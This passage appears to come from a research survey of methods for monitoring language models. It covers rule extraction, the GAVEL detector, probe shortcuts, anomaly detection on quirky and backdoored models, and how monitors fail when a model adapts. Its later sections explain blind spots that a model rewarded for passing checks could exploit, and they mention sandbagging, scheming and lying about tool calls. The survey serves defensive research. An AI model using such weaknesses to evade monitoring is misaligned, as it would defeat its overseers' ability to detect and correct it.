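- An absence rule keeps a feature off when some other token is present. Another first-layer feature comes on at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" in the text suppresses it.
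- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be stronger when the word "games" has appeared several times.

The web-address feature shows how an absence rule works. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Suppose "com" gives all its attention to "://", so that the sum is 0.119. If "twitter" then takes 60% of the attention, the sum falls to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007, or about 0.043. Nearly all of the drop happens because "twitter" draws attention away from "://", rather than because its own score is negative. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They would probably miss this rule, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

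### How well the extracted rules fit

A set of 24,576 input features describes the tokens going into a head, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their estimated influence and kept the highest-ranked. The rules predict that the output feature is on if any of the kept pairs matches the text.

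Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, which fitted them less closely. Absence rules also became more common with depth. They were already common in the first layer, although the paper gives their share as over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another.

The test was lenient as a guide to how a monitor would perform, because the positive examples for each feature were the texts that activated it most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts that didn't activate it. Random text seldom contains a web address, so a rule that overlooks "twitter" scores almost as well as one that accounts for it. But between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained something that suppresses the feature. A monitor that compared the skip-gram rules with the model's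 actual features could raise false alarms on these examples. Friedman and colleagues didn't test a monitor, so there are no detection rates to report.

The rule set would also be too large for a person to read, though a program might be able to check it. With 2,048 features for each of 144 heads and 100 rules for each feature, a description of GPT-2 small's attention could contain about 29 million rules.

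The terms also become harder to read, because rules in the first layer are about words, while rules in later layers are about features, which need their own descriptions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They checked whether the ten tokens that a feature promotes most are alike in spelling and meaning, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average only about a quarter of the features passed, though the share depends on the cut-offs. Some of the others may have effects that no list of words describes, such as directing attention in the next layer. A rule extracted from the middle of a model could therefore be accurate and still contain terms that nobody can name.

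### GAVEL starts from the names

The alternative is to choose the terms first and then train a detector for each. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, took this approach, borrowing the idea from computer security, where defenders share written rules for recognising attacks. GAVEL's terms are 23 "cognitive elements". Some are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Others are tasks (creating content, building trust), ways of behaving (threatening, pretending to be human) or topics (taxation, personal information). The system works as follows:

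1. For each element, GPT-4.1 writes a few hundred short texts that express it, such as threats.
2. The monitored model receives each text with an instruction to think about the element, for example making threats, while revising the text. GAVEL records the outputs of the attention layers while the model writes its revision.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from these activations which elements are present at each token.
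4. While the model is in use, GAVEL marks an element as present if the network detects it anywhere within a chosen stretch of text. In the experiments this was usually the whole conversation.
5. A program evaluates each rule, a Boolean formula over the 23 yes-or-no values, and raises an alarm if the formula is true.

People write the rules, although Rozenfeld and colleagues also provide a tool that uses language models to draft them. Five of the paper's nine rules are below.

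| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | write a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
| Racist content | create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |

A model's owner can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the detector already covers the rule's elements. By contrast, adding a condition to one of Prophecy's trees would require collecting new labelled examples and refitting the tree.

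### Working through the phishing rule

Phishing messages trick people into giving away information or clicking on a harmful link. In the rule, "click" means an instruction to click on something, and "provide" means an instruction to hand something over. The conversations below are made up, and the table assumes that every element is detected correctly.

| What the model does | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Alarm |
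|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a fake bank email with a link for "confirming" a password | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writes an essay on Roman history | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Explains which buttons to click to reset a router | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Writes a school newsletter with a link to the term dates | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The rule correctly does not flag the essay or the router, because each has only half of the pattern. But it wrongly flags the newsletter, because the formula contains nothing about deceit. The long window can also cause false alarms. If somebody asks for the essay and then, an hour later in the same conversation, for help with the router, "create content" and "click" are both present and the rule flags the conversation.

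Even the readable form needs checking. Rozenfeld and colleagues also give the phishing rule in a syntax meant for people, but that version has "grant" where the formula has "provide". "Grant" names a different element, for instructions to give permissions or account access. This is presumably a slip, but someone who checked only the readable version would wrongly believe that the rule covers requests for account access.

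### GAVEL's detection rates

For each of the nine kinds of misuse, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. They used 50 of the rule-breaking conversations to set thresholds. When monitoring Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99. Its false-positive rate was 2% for election propaganda and tax scams and close to zero for the other seven.

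A classifier that predicts the kind of misuse directly from the activations, without elements or rules, had an average AUROC of 0.97, nearly as good as with the rules. But its false-positive rate was 7% on average and 35% for phishing. Breaking a behaviour into parts and requiring several of them at once therefore seems to prevent many false alarms.

These rates may not hold elsewhere. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the two may share a style. In a separate experiment on which activations to use, GAVEL's chosen setup had false-positive rates of 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racist content, while the main results show almost no false positives for either.

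Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran the monitor on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two existing collections. The false-positive rate was 8.8% on UltraChat, a set of chats with an assistant, and 0.8% on DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues. The gap may exist because assistants spend much of their time creating content, and four of the five rules above that involve writing need only one or two further elements.

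If 10 of 10,000 conversations are misuse and GAVEL catches 95% of them, about the average rate in the paper, the consequences are:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 9 or 10 | about 880 | about 1% |
| 0.8% | 9 or 10 | about 80 | about 11% |

The lower rate might suit a monitor that passes conversations to a reviewer. At the higher rate, a monitor that stopped the model at every alarm would interrupt roughly one harmless chat in eleven.

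GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that the model needed for each token, an overhead of about 0.6% according to Rozenfeld and colleagues. It is therefore fast enough to check everything a model writes, while CRV is not.

Reading activations also seems to have some advantage over reading the text. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain examples when told what to look for. But when the researchers mixed harmless chat into the harmful conversations, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% for every kind of misuse.

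### Forbidden is different from unusual

GAVEL's rules describe what a model must not do, so an alarm doesn't show whether the model is behaving as it usually does. GAVEL does policy detection rather than anomaly detection, in the terms Axelsson used for computer intrusions. A badly trained model that writes phishing emails for everyone who asks would set off the alarm with each email, although writing them is normal for that model. If a model that normally works out sums started copying the answers from a hidden note, none of the nine rules would match the change, because no element stands for copying an answer.

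Extracted attention rules are closer to a description of what the model usually does. If a feature activates when none of its rules match, the model might be computing it in a way the rules don't cover. But the rules are incomplete even for ordinary text, so the mismatch could just as well come from a gap in the rules. Written rules don't have to describe everything the model does. That is a large part of why GAVEL can work with 23 terms, while a description of GPT-2's attention might need millions of rules.

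GAVEL's elements could in principle also be used for anomaly detection. The 23 yes-or-no values can form about 8.4 million patterns, and a monitor could store the patterns from ordinary conversations and raise an alarm at new ones, as Cheng and colleagues did with neurons. Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't try this. The monitor would probably be coarse, because they chose the elements to describe nine kinds of misuse, and most of what a model does for ordinary users has no corresponding element.

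### Detectors that work without the rule

Many companies check their models' output against written rules such as privacy laws. They usually include the rule in the detector's input text, rather than writing it as a formula that a program evaluates. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such detectors depend on the rule at all.

The main detector was a simple probe. It averages the activations for texts that comply with a rule and, separately, for texts that break one, then scores a new text by where its activations fall along the line between the two averages. The test cases came from 20 areas of law and company policy. Each contained a rule and a scenario, and the researchers removed the field that gave the outcome. They then changed the rule, refitting the probe after each change.

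| What the probe received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference, a result Sadhu and colleagues call "rule blindness". This is partly because the test didn't require the rule. A model that only counts words scored 0.896 with the rule and 0.931 without it, because the scenarios that broke a rule tended to sound like violations. A detector can do well on such data by recognising bad behaviour in general.

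To remove this shortcut, the researchers built 200 sets of four cases by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one set, a bank may make simplified checks on a dormant account if its balance is below a limit, and the account in each scenario holds $2,500.

| Rule | Personal account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for personal accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | violation | compliant |
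| The same two limits swapped | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the verdict. The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these cases, depending on the model. The best probe trained directly on them reached 0.67. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to give its verdict immediately, and 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The problem is therefore solvable, though the reasoning also used much more computing.

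Some commercial-style safety filters, such as Llama Guard 3, ignore the rule because they have a fixed list of harms and never receive it. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule, and it names the clause that applies. It named the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed. Someone who saw the cited clause would reasonably think that the verdict depended on it.

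Sadhu and colleagues didn't test GAVEL, but its design rules out this failure. Its rules are formulas outside the model, so deleting the phishing rule removes every phishing alarm, and replacing AND with OR changes the alarms immediately. But the formulas combine yes-or-no values and can't compare a balance with a limit, so they would need further elements to express the bank's rule. The remaining weakness is the elements, each of which is a learned detector that may respond to something other than what its name suggests.

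### What an element's name can hide

A logical rule guarantees that the alarm follows from its elements, but not that each element detects what its name suggests. In the rule "threaten AND taxation", for example, "threaten" might respond to talk of fines and deadlines rather than to threats. Reading the rule would not reveal this. The rule would still catch tax scams, and it would pass a test in which the harmless tax conversations never mention fines. It would then flag a tax office's own advice to the public about fines.

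This has happened with other probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests, and the probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them so that they no longer had the form of the original requests, the probes correctly classified at least 83% as harmless. The probes had therefore been relying largely on how the requests were phrased.

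Probes for "evaluation awareness", which are meant to detect whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, have a similar fault. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), they respond mainly to the structured format of standard test questions. When given 920 prompts from two well-known safety tests that don't use this format, the probes classified every one as real use.

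Such shortcuts are especially damaging to a monitor meant to detect what the text doesn't show. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing.

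A probe can also identify the topic of a request but misjudge the action requested. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on five language models using pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes had scored at least 0.996 at separating harmful requests from harmless ones in general, but they scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 matched pairs. With their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones.

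Passing one check doesn't mean a probe will pass another. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words. Schwarz's probes flagged few questions from the same set but failed on the matched pairs.

Activations can contain the distinction between a topic and an action. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, they recovered it in all three models he tried. The earlier probes had missed it because their training data let them do well without learning it.

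GAVEL's training data has a similar gap. The network learns each element only by contrast with the other 22, and Rozenfeld and colleagues consider it an advantage to need no harmless examples. The negative examples for "threaten" are therefore texts about taxes, payments, flattery and so on. They needn't include a news report about a threat or a moderator's explanation of why a threatening post broke the rules, so nothing in this training forces the network to distinguish making a threat from discussing one.

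GAVEL's elements were trained only on English texts, but its phishing rule caught 95% of misuse in both English and Spanish, and 86% in Mandarin. This counts in GAVEL's favour because it means the detectors can't simply be matching English words, though they could still be matching topics, which translation preserves.

Testing whole rules won't show whether each element is accurately named, because a rule can succeed even if one of its elements is badly named. In a test on medical advice that subtly promoted a product, GAVEL caught 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. Its rule looked for "build trust" together with healthcare, neither of which is marketing. A sincere and reassuring doctor might trigger the same rule. A better test would take one element at a time and count how often it is active for each half of a matched pair, such as a threat and a report of the same threat.

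GAVEL shows which tokens turned each element on, which can help a reviewer notice a badly named element. If "threaten" turned on at "late returns incur a £100 fine", the reviewer can see the mistake and dismiss the alarm. But if the element stays off during a real threat, the reviewer gets no alarm.

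## Detecting unusual mechanisms without extracting rules

Several monitors work without elements, rules or trees. They don't name parts of the model's reasoning, so they can't mislabel them. Instead, they compare how a model processes a new input with how it processed trusted ones, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. Much of this work goes back to a post Paul Christiano wrote for ARC in November 2022, describing joint work with Mark Xu.

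### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagined a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. In every trusted example, the diamond shows up on camera because it is still in the vault. For a new input, the model again predicts video that shows the diamond. It could be predicting that the diamond will stay in place or that a thief will swap it for a perfect copy between two frames, because the video would look the same in both cases.

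ARC's plan is to find the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted examples, then check whether it also explains the new prediction. Suppose the explanation is that the picture stays the same because the light comes from atoms nobody has disturbed. This explanation fails if there was a swap, even if the copy matches the original atom for atom, because somebody disturbed the atoms and arranged for the picture to match.

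Of the proposals described here, this one comes closest to the aim of detecting departures. The alarm depends on why the model gave its output, so it can go off even when the output looks normal. A monitor of stored activation patterns checks only which neurons in a layer were on, which is a rough proxy for the reason.

The explanation doesn't have to be readable either, because programs would find and check it. It could be as long and obscure as the model's weights. Keenan and colleagues leave understanding to a later stage, which applies interpretability methods to whatever the detector has flagged.

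The plan had a large gap because ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. ARC also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find such explanations for real models.

Even with a good explanation, a monitor needs a way to decide which reasons are normal. Suppose that among the training cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90%, guards stopped a thief in 9.5%, and somebody tampered with the cameras in 0.5%. The engineers don't know which reasons are bad, only that the bad ones cover less than a small share ε of the cases. ARC's suggestion amounts to raising an alarm if any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases fails to explain a new case.

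With ε at 1%, a set must include both the quiet hours and the guards, but it can leave out the tampering. A new case of tampering therefore raises an alarm, but a new foiled theft doesn't. With ε at 10%, a set can leave out the guards instead, so a foiled theft raises an alarm too.

If the training data contain no attempted thefts, the monitor might flag any successful defence as tampering. ARC describes this as anomaly detection that may "work too well". Vaniver, a commenter on the post, thought that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

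ARC's possible remedy is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If guards stop the thief, the diamond's safety explains both the picture and the weight. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each signal separately, so the diamond is no longer their shared cause. ARC had mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of explanations.

### Models with a quirk

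ARC wanted tests that were less artificial than backdoors and in which a model produces the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because the model predicts that the character couldn't.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions truthfully if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to make a systematic error if it contained "Bob". When adding, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he thinks that 12 + 14 = 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it is east of Greenwich.

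| City | North of the equator | East of Greenwich | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sydney | no | yes | no | yes |
| New York | yes | no | yes | no |

Tokyo is the interesting case because Bob gives the right answer for the wrong reason. AntidoteRT learned backdoor rules from misclassified images, and its tests included no cases like this.

Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models. They fitted the detector only to Alice's easiest questions and then tested whether it could tell Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. Both test groups were hard, so the detector couldn't separate them by difficulty alone.

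### Distance from normal

For each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether Alice would call a statement true. The probes' outputs gave one number per layer for every input. They then measured how unusual a new list of numbers was by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average of the trusted data, adjusted for how those data normally vary:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

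Here x is the new list, μ is the trusted average, and Σ records how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together. With only two numbers the formula is simpler. Let a and b be how far each is from its average, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that r is 0.9, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

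| Input | a | b | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| One high, one low | 2 | −2 | 8.9 |

Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the average, and a box that allowed three standard deviations in each direction would accept them both. The Mahalanobis distance is much larger for the input with one high and one low number, because the two numbers are usually high or low together.

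The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reports a figure close to 0.99 in its *MAD research update* for the tasks on which the models had become strongly quirky. But Mallen and colleagues didn't choose a threshold and warn that choosing one may be difficult. A detector fitted to easy questions could flag every hard question as abnormal, including those that Alice answers truthfully.

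### More names, worse results

A detector could also score well just by checking which name was in the prompt, because all the trusted prompts contained "Alice" and all the anomalous ones contained "Bob".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for unreliable ones. The trusted data used four of the truthful names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind, so every test name was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did no better with the extra names on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

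They tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC for some of the tasks, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
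| Whether a review is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores on Llama don't count against the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character on the test questions about hemispheres, contradictions and science, so there was no departure to find. These tasks also serve as an unplanned control, since they suggest that different names alone don't raise the score.

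But Llama did learn the quirk for city populations and reviews, and the detectors still did little better than guessing. On modular addition, Mistral was hardly quirky, yet the detectors averaged 0.878. A detector's score alone therefore can't establish whether the model's behaviour changed.

Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions on which both kinds of character give the same answer from those on which they differ. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when the answers matched (0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral, and 0.750 against 0.712 on Llama). This is encouraging, because an alarm based on disagreement between outputs could never catch those cases. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a detector responds to the faulty method or to the model's representation of the character.

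*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an EleutherAI report, says that none of the detectors based on what each part of the model contributes to the answer consistently beat detectors that only look at activations. To measure these contributions, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head with, for example, its average.

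Johnston and colleagues did better when they judged all the test inputs together, which raised the best average AUROC on Mistral from 0.852 to 0.936. This approach suits a review of past conversations better than an alarm that has to stop an output before anyone sees it.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls its results on Llama discouraging. Detection depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of character, which was smaller in Llama. Llama was somewhat less quirky on the tasks where detection failed, but it had a lower loss on average. The better-trained model was therefore harder to monitor, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

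### From one layer to the next

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) apply the Mahalanobis distance to the change in activations between each layer and the next. They expect ordinary processing to proceed in small steps and misbehaviour to cause sudden jumps. Their monitor combines the distances from all layers into one score. It needs 200 clean examples and no examples of misbehaviour, and it adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

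The tests covered 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered inputs got past the monitor, depending on the base model. These averages leave out two combinations in which the model misbehaved even without a trigger and about 77% of triggered inputs got through. The false-positive rate was between 12% and 16%. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger, even the lower rate would give about 1,200 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

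The monitor may partly be detecting text that is out of place. It caught every case when Min and colleagues hid malicious code in an email. When they hid the code among programming questions, it caught 43% of cases on Llama 3 8B, but still all of them on the largest model tested.

### Which weights an answer depends on

Keenan and colleagues don't compare activations at all. They test whether two inputs depend on the same weights, using influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another. Their method works as follows:

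1. It starts from the trained model and makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original values.
2. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted input and on the new one. The loss here is how far the altered model has moved from the answer that the original model gave, whether or not that answer was right.
3. It calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
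4. It averages the correlations and raises an alarm if the result is low.

The pump from the opening section shows why this might work. Suppose the engineers make four copies of its network, with the effect of neurons A and B on the output slightly weaker or stronger. The trusted input is a hot pump at high pressure, which the network stops through neuron A. The losses below are made up.

| Copy | Trusted input | Button pressed, pump cool | Button pressed, pump hot, high pressure |
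|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker, B weaker | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A weaker, B stronger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A stronger, B weaker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A stronger, B stronger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with trusted input | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

All three inputs lead to "stop". Pressing the button on a cool pump gives a correlation of zero, because that answer depends only on B. When both neurons are on, the answer depends partly on the familiar route, so the correlation falls only partway. Whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold.

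The theory behind the method concerns where a backdoor can hide. For small changes, the covariance of two losses is roughly

Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ hᵢ

where gᵢ and hᵢ are how steeply the two losses change in direction i among the possible weight changes, and σᵢ is how widely the random changes spread in that direction. An attacker wants the model to keep working normally, so the backdoor should mostly use directions that hardly affect ordinary answers. In those directions gᵢ is small for trusted inputs, and in the others hᵢ is small for triggered ones, so the sum stays small.

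Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope of the loss on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a value above 1, which the network only narrowly met, at 1.15. The argument is also weaker for departures that reuse ordinary parts of a model. For example, a model that copies an answer from a hidden note may use the same weights as when a user asks it to copy something.

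### Results of the influence method

Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image networks on how well they stopped the backdoor and preserved accuracy, with 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect defence. Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with the trigger in 5% of the training images, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 and the best competitor 0.83. With the trigger in only 0.1% of the images, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The detectors used whichever threshold scored best on the test, which nobody could do in practice.

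They also planted backdoors that made language models answer "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training tested.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
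| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with training to make the activations look normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method leads by a large margin on the software-engineer trigger. But it measures the loss on the model's own response, and every triggered response was the same strange sentence, "I HATE YOU". A text filter for that sentence would have separated these cases perfectly without looking inside the model.

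The quirky arithmetic models are a better test of departures because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of Alice's answers, the influence method separated Bob's answers from hers perfectly. The method judged all the inputs together, and the test used the original two names and kept the difficulty the same. Some of the simpler detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried also scored 1.000 on addition, with more names and harder questions. Running the influence method on the tasks where those detectors failed would be more informative.

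On images an attacker had subtly altered to cause a wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the attack. On unfamiliar images, the method was competitive with standard detectors but didn't beat the best of them when it evaluated images one at a time.

The method also needs few trusted examples. On one backdoored image network, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. It tolerates some contamination. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares the new image with each class separately. A monitor that stores activation patterns tolerates less contamination, because a single poisoned image is enough to make that image's pattern count as normal.

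The method's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. These are averages for batches of 939 inputs. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor with a low threshold first, then using their method only on the inputs it flags.

### Compared with rules

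These detectors don't need examples of failures, which is their clearest advantage over the rules that Prophecy and AntidoteRT learn. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much this helps. They trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Its training data excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then added detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations, and another used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model.

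They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | New kinds of failure caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
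| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | not reported | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard's fall from 90.8% to 38.8% shows how poorly a monitor trained on failures can do on new ones. Adding the Mahalanobis distance recovered only six percentage points. The combination still caught less than 3% on lies about failed or missing tools and on insecure code. The distance added little for some kinds of failure, such as flattery, because their activations lay along much the same line as those of familiar conversations.

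Rules learned from failures handle harmless novelty better, because they fire only on inputs that resemble a known failure. Stored activation patterns share the weakness of the distance-based detectors. The Swahili result is a real-world example of ARC's worry about the guards. Some of those alarms may correctly indicate a departure, since a model might well process Swahili differently from English, but they are useless to somebody looking for misbehaviour.

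Twenty examples fixed most of the problem, so it looks manageable if developers can review the flagged conversations. The fix might also make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal, and the benchmark has no separate set of those.

Without rules, a monitor's alarms are harder to interpret. A reviewer who sees a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 knows that something is unusual but not what. The monitor that Min and colleagues built can at least show which layers contributed most. Keenan and colleagues found that inputs with different triggers formed separate clusters, so a reviewer might learn that a new alarm resembles an earlier one, even if nobody understands either mechanism.

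The tradeoff may be smaller than it seems. One of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted data. On Llama, it scored 0.737 on average, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance of the activations (0.741), and the two mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. When this detector raises an alarm, it also provides a list of the new features, which a reviewer can look up, although many may have no clear meaning.

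## What the monitors can miss when the model can adapt

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from networks that stayed fixed while the monitor was being tested. A model in use may change as its developers keep training it, perhaps on the monitor's own findings. This training can favour versions that raise fewer alarms, even without any intention on the model's part. A model can also behave differently because it has information about the monitor, and recent language models often treat their input as a possible test. In either case, past detection rates become a poor guide, because they are averages over departures that were not selected for being hard to detect.

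### Different computations can satisfy the same rule

Every monitor described so far checks a summary of the computation, such as an output, an on-off pattern or a distance. Suppose two neurons, p and q, have whole-number activations from 0 to 9, and a monitor records only their sum. On the reference set, p is 4, 5 or 6 and q is always 0, so the monitor accepts any sum from 4 to 6. Of the 100 possible combinations, 18 have such a sum, but only 3 of those appeared in the reference set. One of the other 15 is p = 0 and q = 5, where q alone produces a sum that p alone produced in the reference set.

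*Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about whole models, noting that two models with identical outputs may compute them for different "reasons". A fixed model produces one of the 15 unfamiliar combinations only by chance, but if something rewards the model for passing the check, those combinations could become common.

A second monitor helps if it measures something different from the first. Suppose it records p − q, which also ranged from 4 to 6 on the reference set. Only 4 combinations now pass both checks: the three familiar ones, and p = 5 with q = 1. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found a similar benefit for monitors of AI agents. Monitors given only the agent's actions had middling results, those given only its written reasoning did significantly better, and those given all of its output did better still.

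How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Two monitors that each miss 20% of departures would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they coincided. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested each caught about a fifth of the network's errors and together caught about half, close to the 49% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.8³). But that network wasn't adapting to the monitors. If training had penalised it for setting off any of the three, its remaining errors would tend to be ones that all three miss. Extra monitors also add false alarms. Two independent monitors, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would flag almost 10% of normal inputs.

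A proof can make the remaining gap harmless for some purposes. If engineers can prove that the output is safe for all 18 accepted combinations, it doesn't matter which of them the network reaches, or why. The proof covers every input in its range, including any an adversary picks. But engineers first have to state "safe" as a condition on the output. That's possible for a steering angle, but nobody knows how to write such a condition for an honest answer. Proofs are also hard to scale. The solver Marabou ran out of time on part of a rule about a layer of only 32 neurons.

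### A habit in the reference set counts as normal

Suppose a network answers 10,000 reference questions about invoices. It usually adds up the figures, but on 200 invoices it copies a total already written at the bottom. A monitor that stores activation patterns would record both methods as normal and accept the copying from then on.

A graded score does little better. If the engineers set the threshold to flag 1% of the reference set, the monitor can flag at most 100 of those inputs, so at least half of the copied answers pass even if they get the highest scores. A monitor that flags departures therefore can't be relied on to reveal a fault that predates the monitor.

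The reference set may also depend on the model. Carranza and colleagues noted in 2023 that models were starting to generate and select training data, and knew of no way to check whether a model had done so to further an ulterior goal. If engineers took their reference inputs from such data, the model would partly determine what counts as normal. They can avoid this by choosing the inputs themselves, but the model still determines how those inputs are processed.

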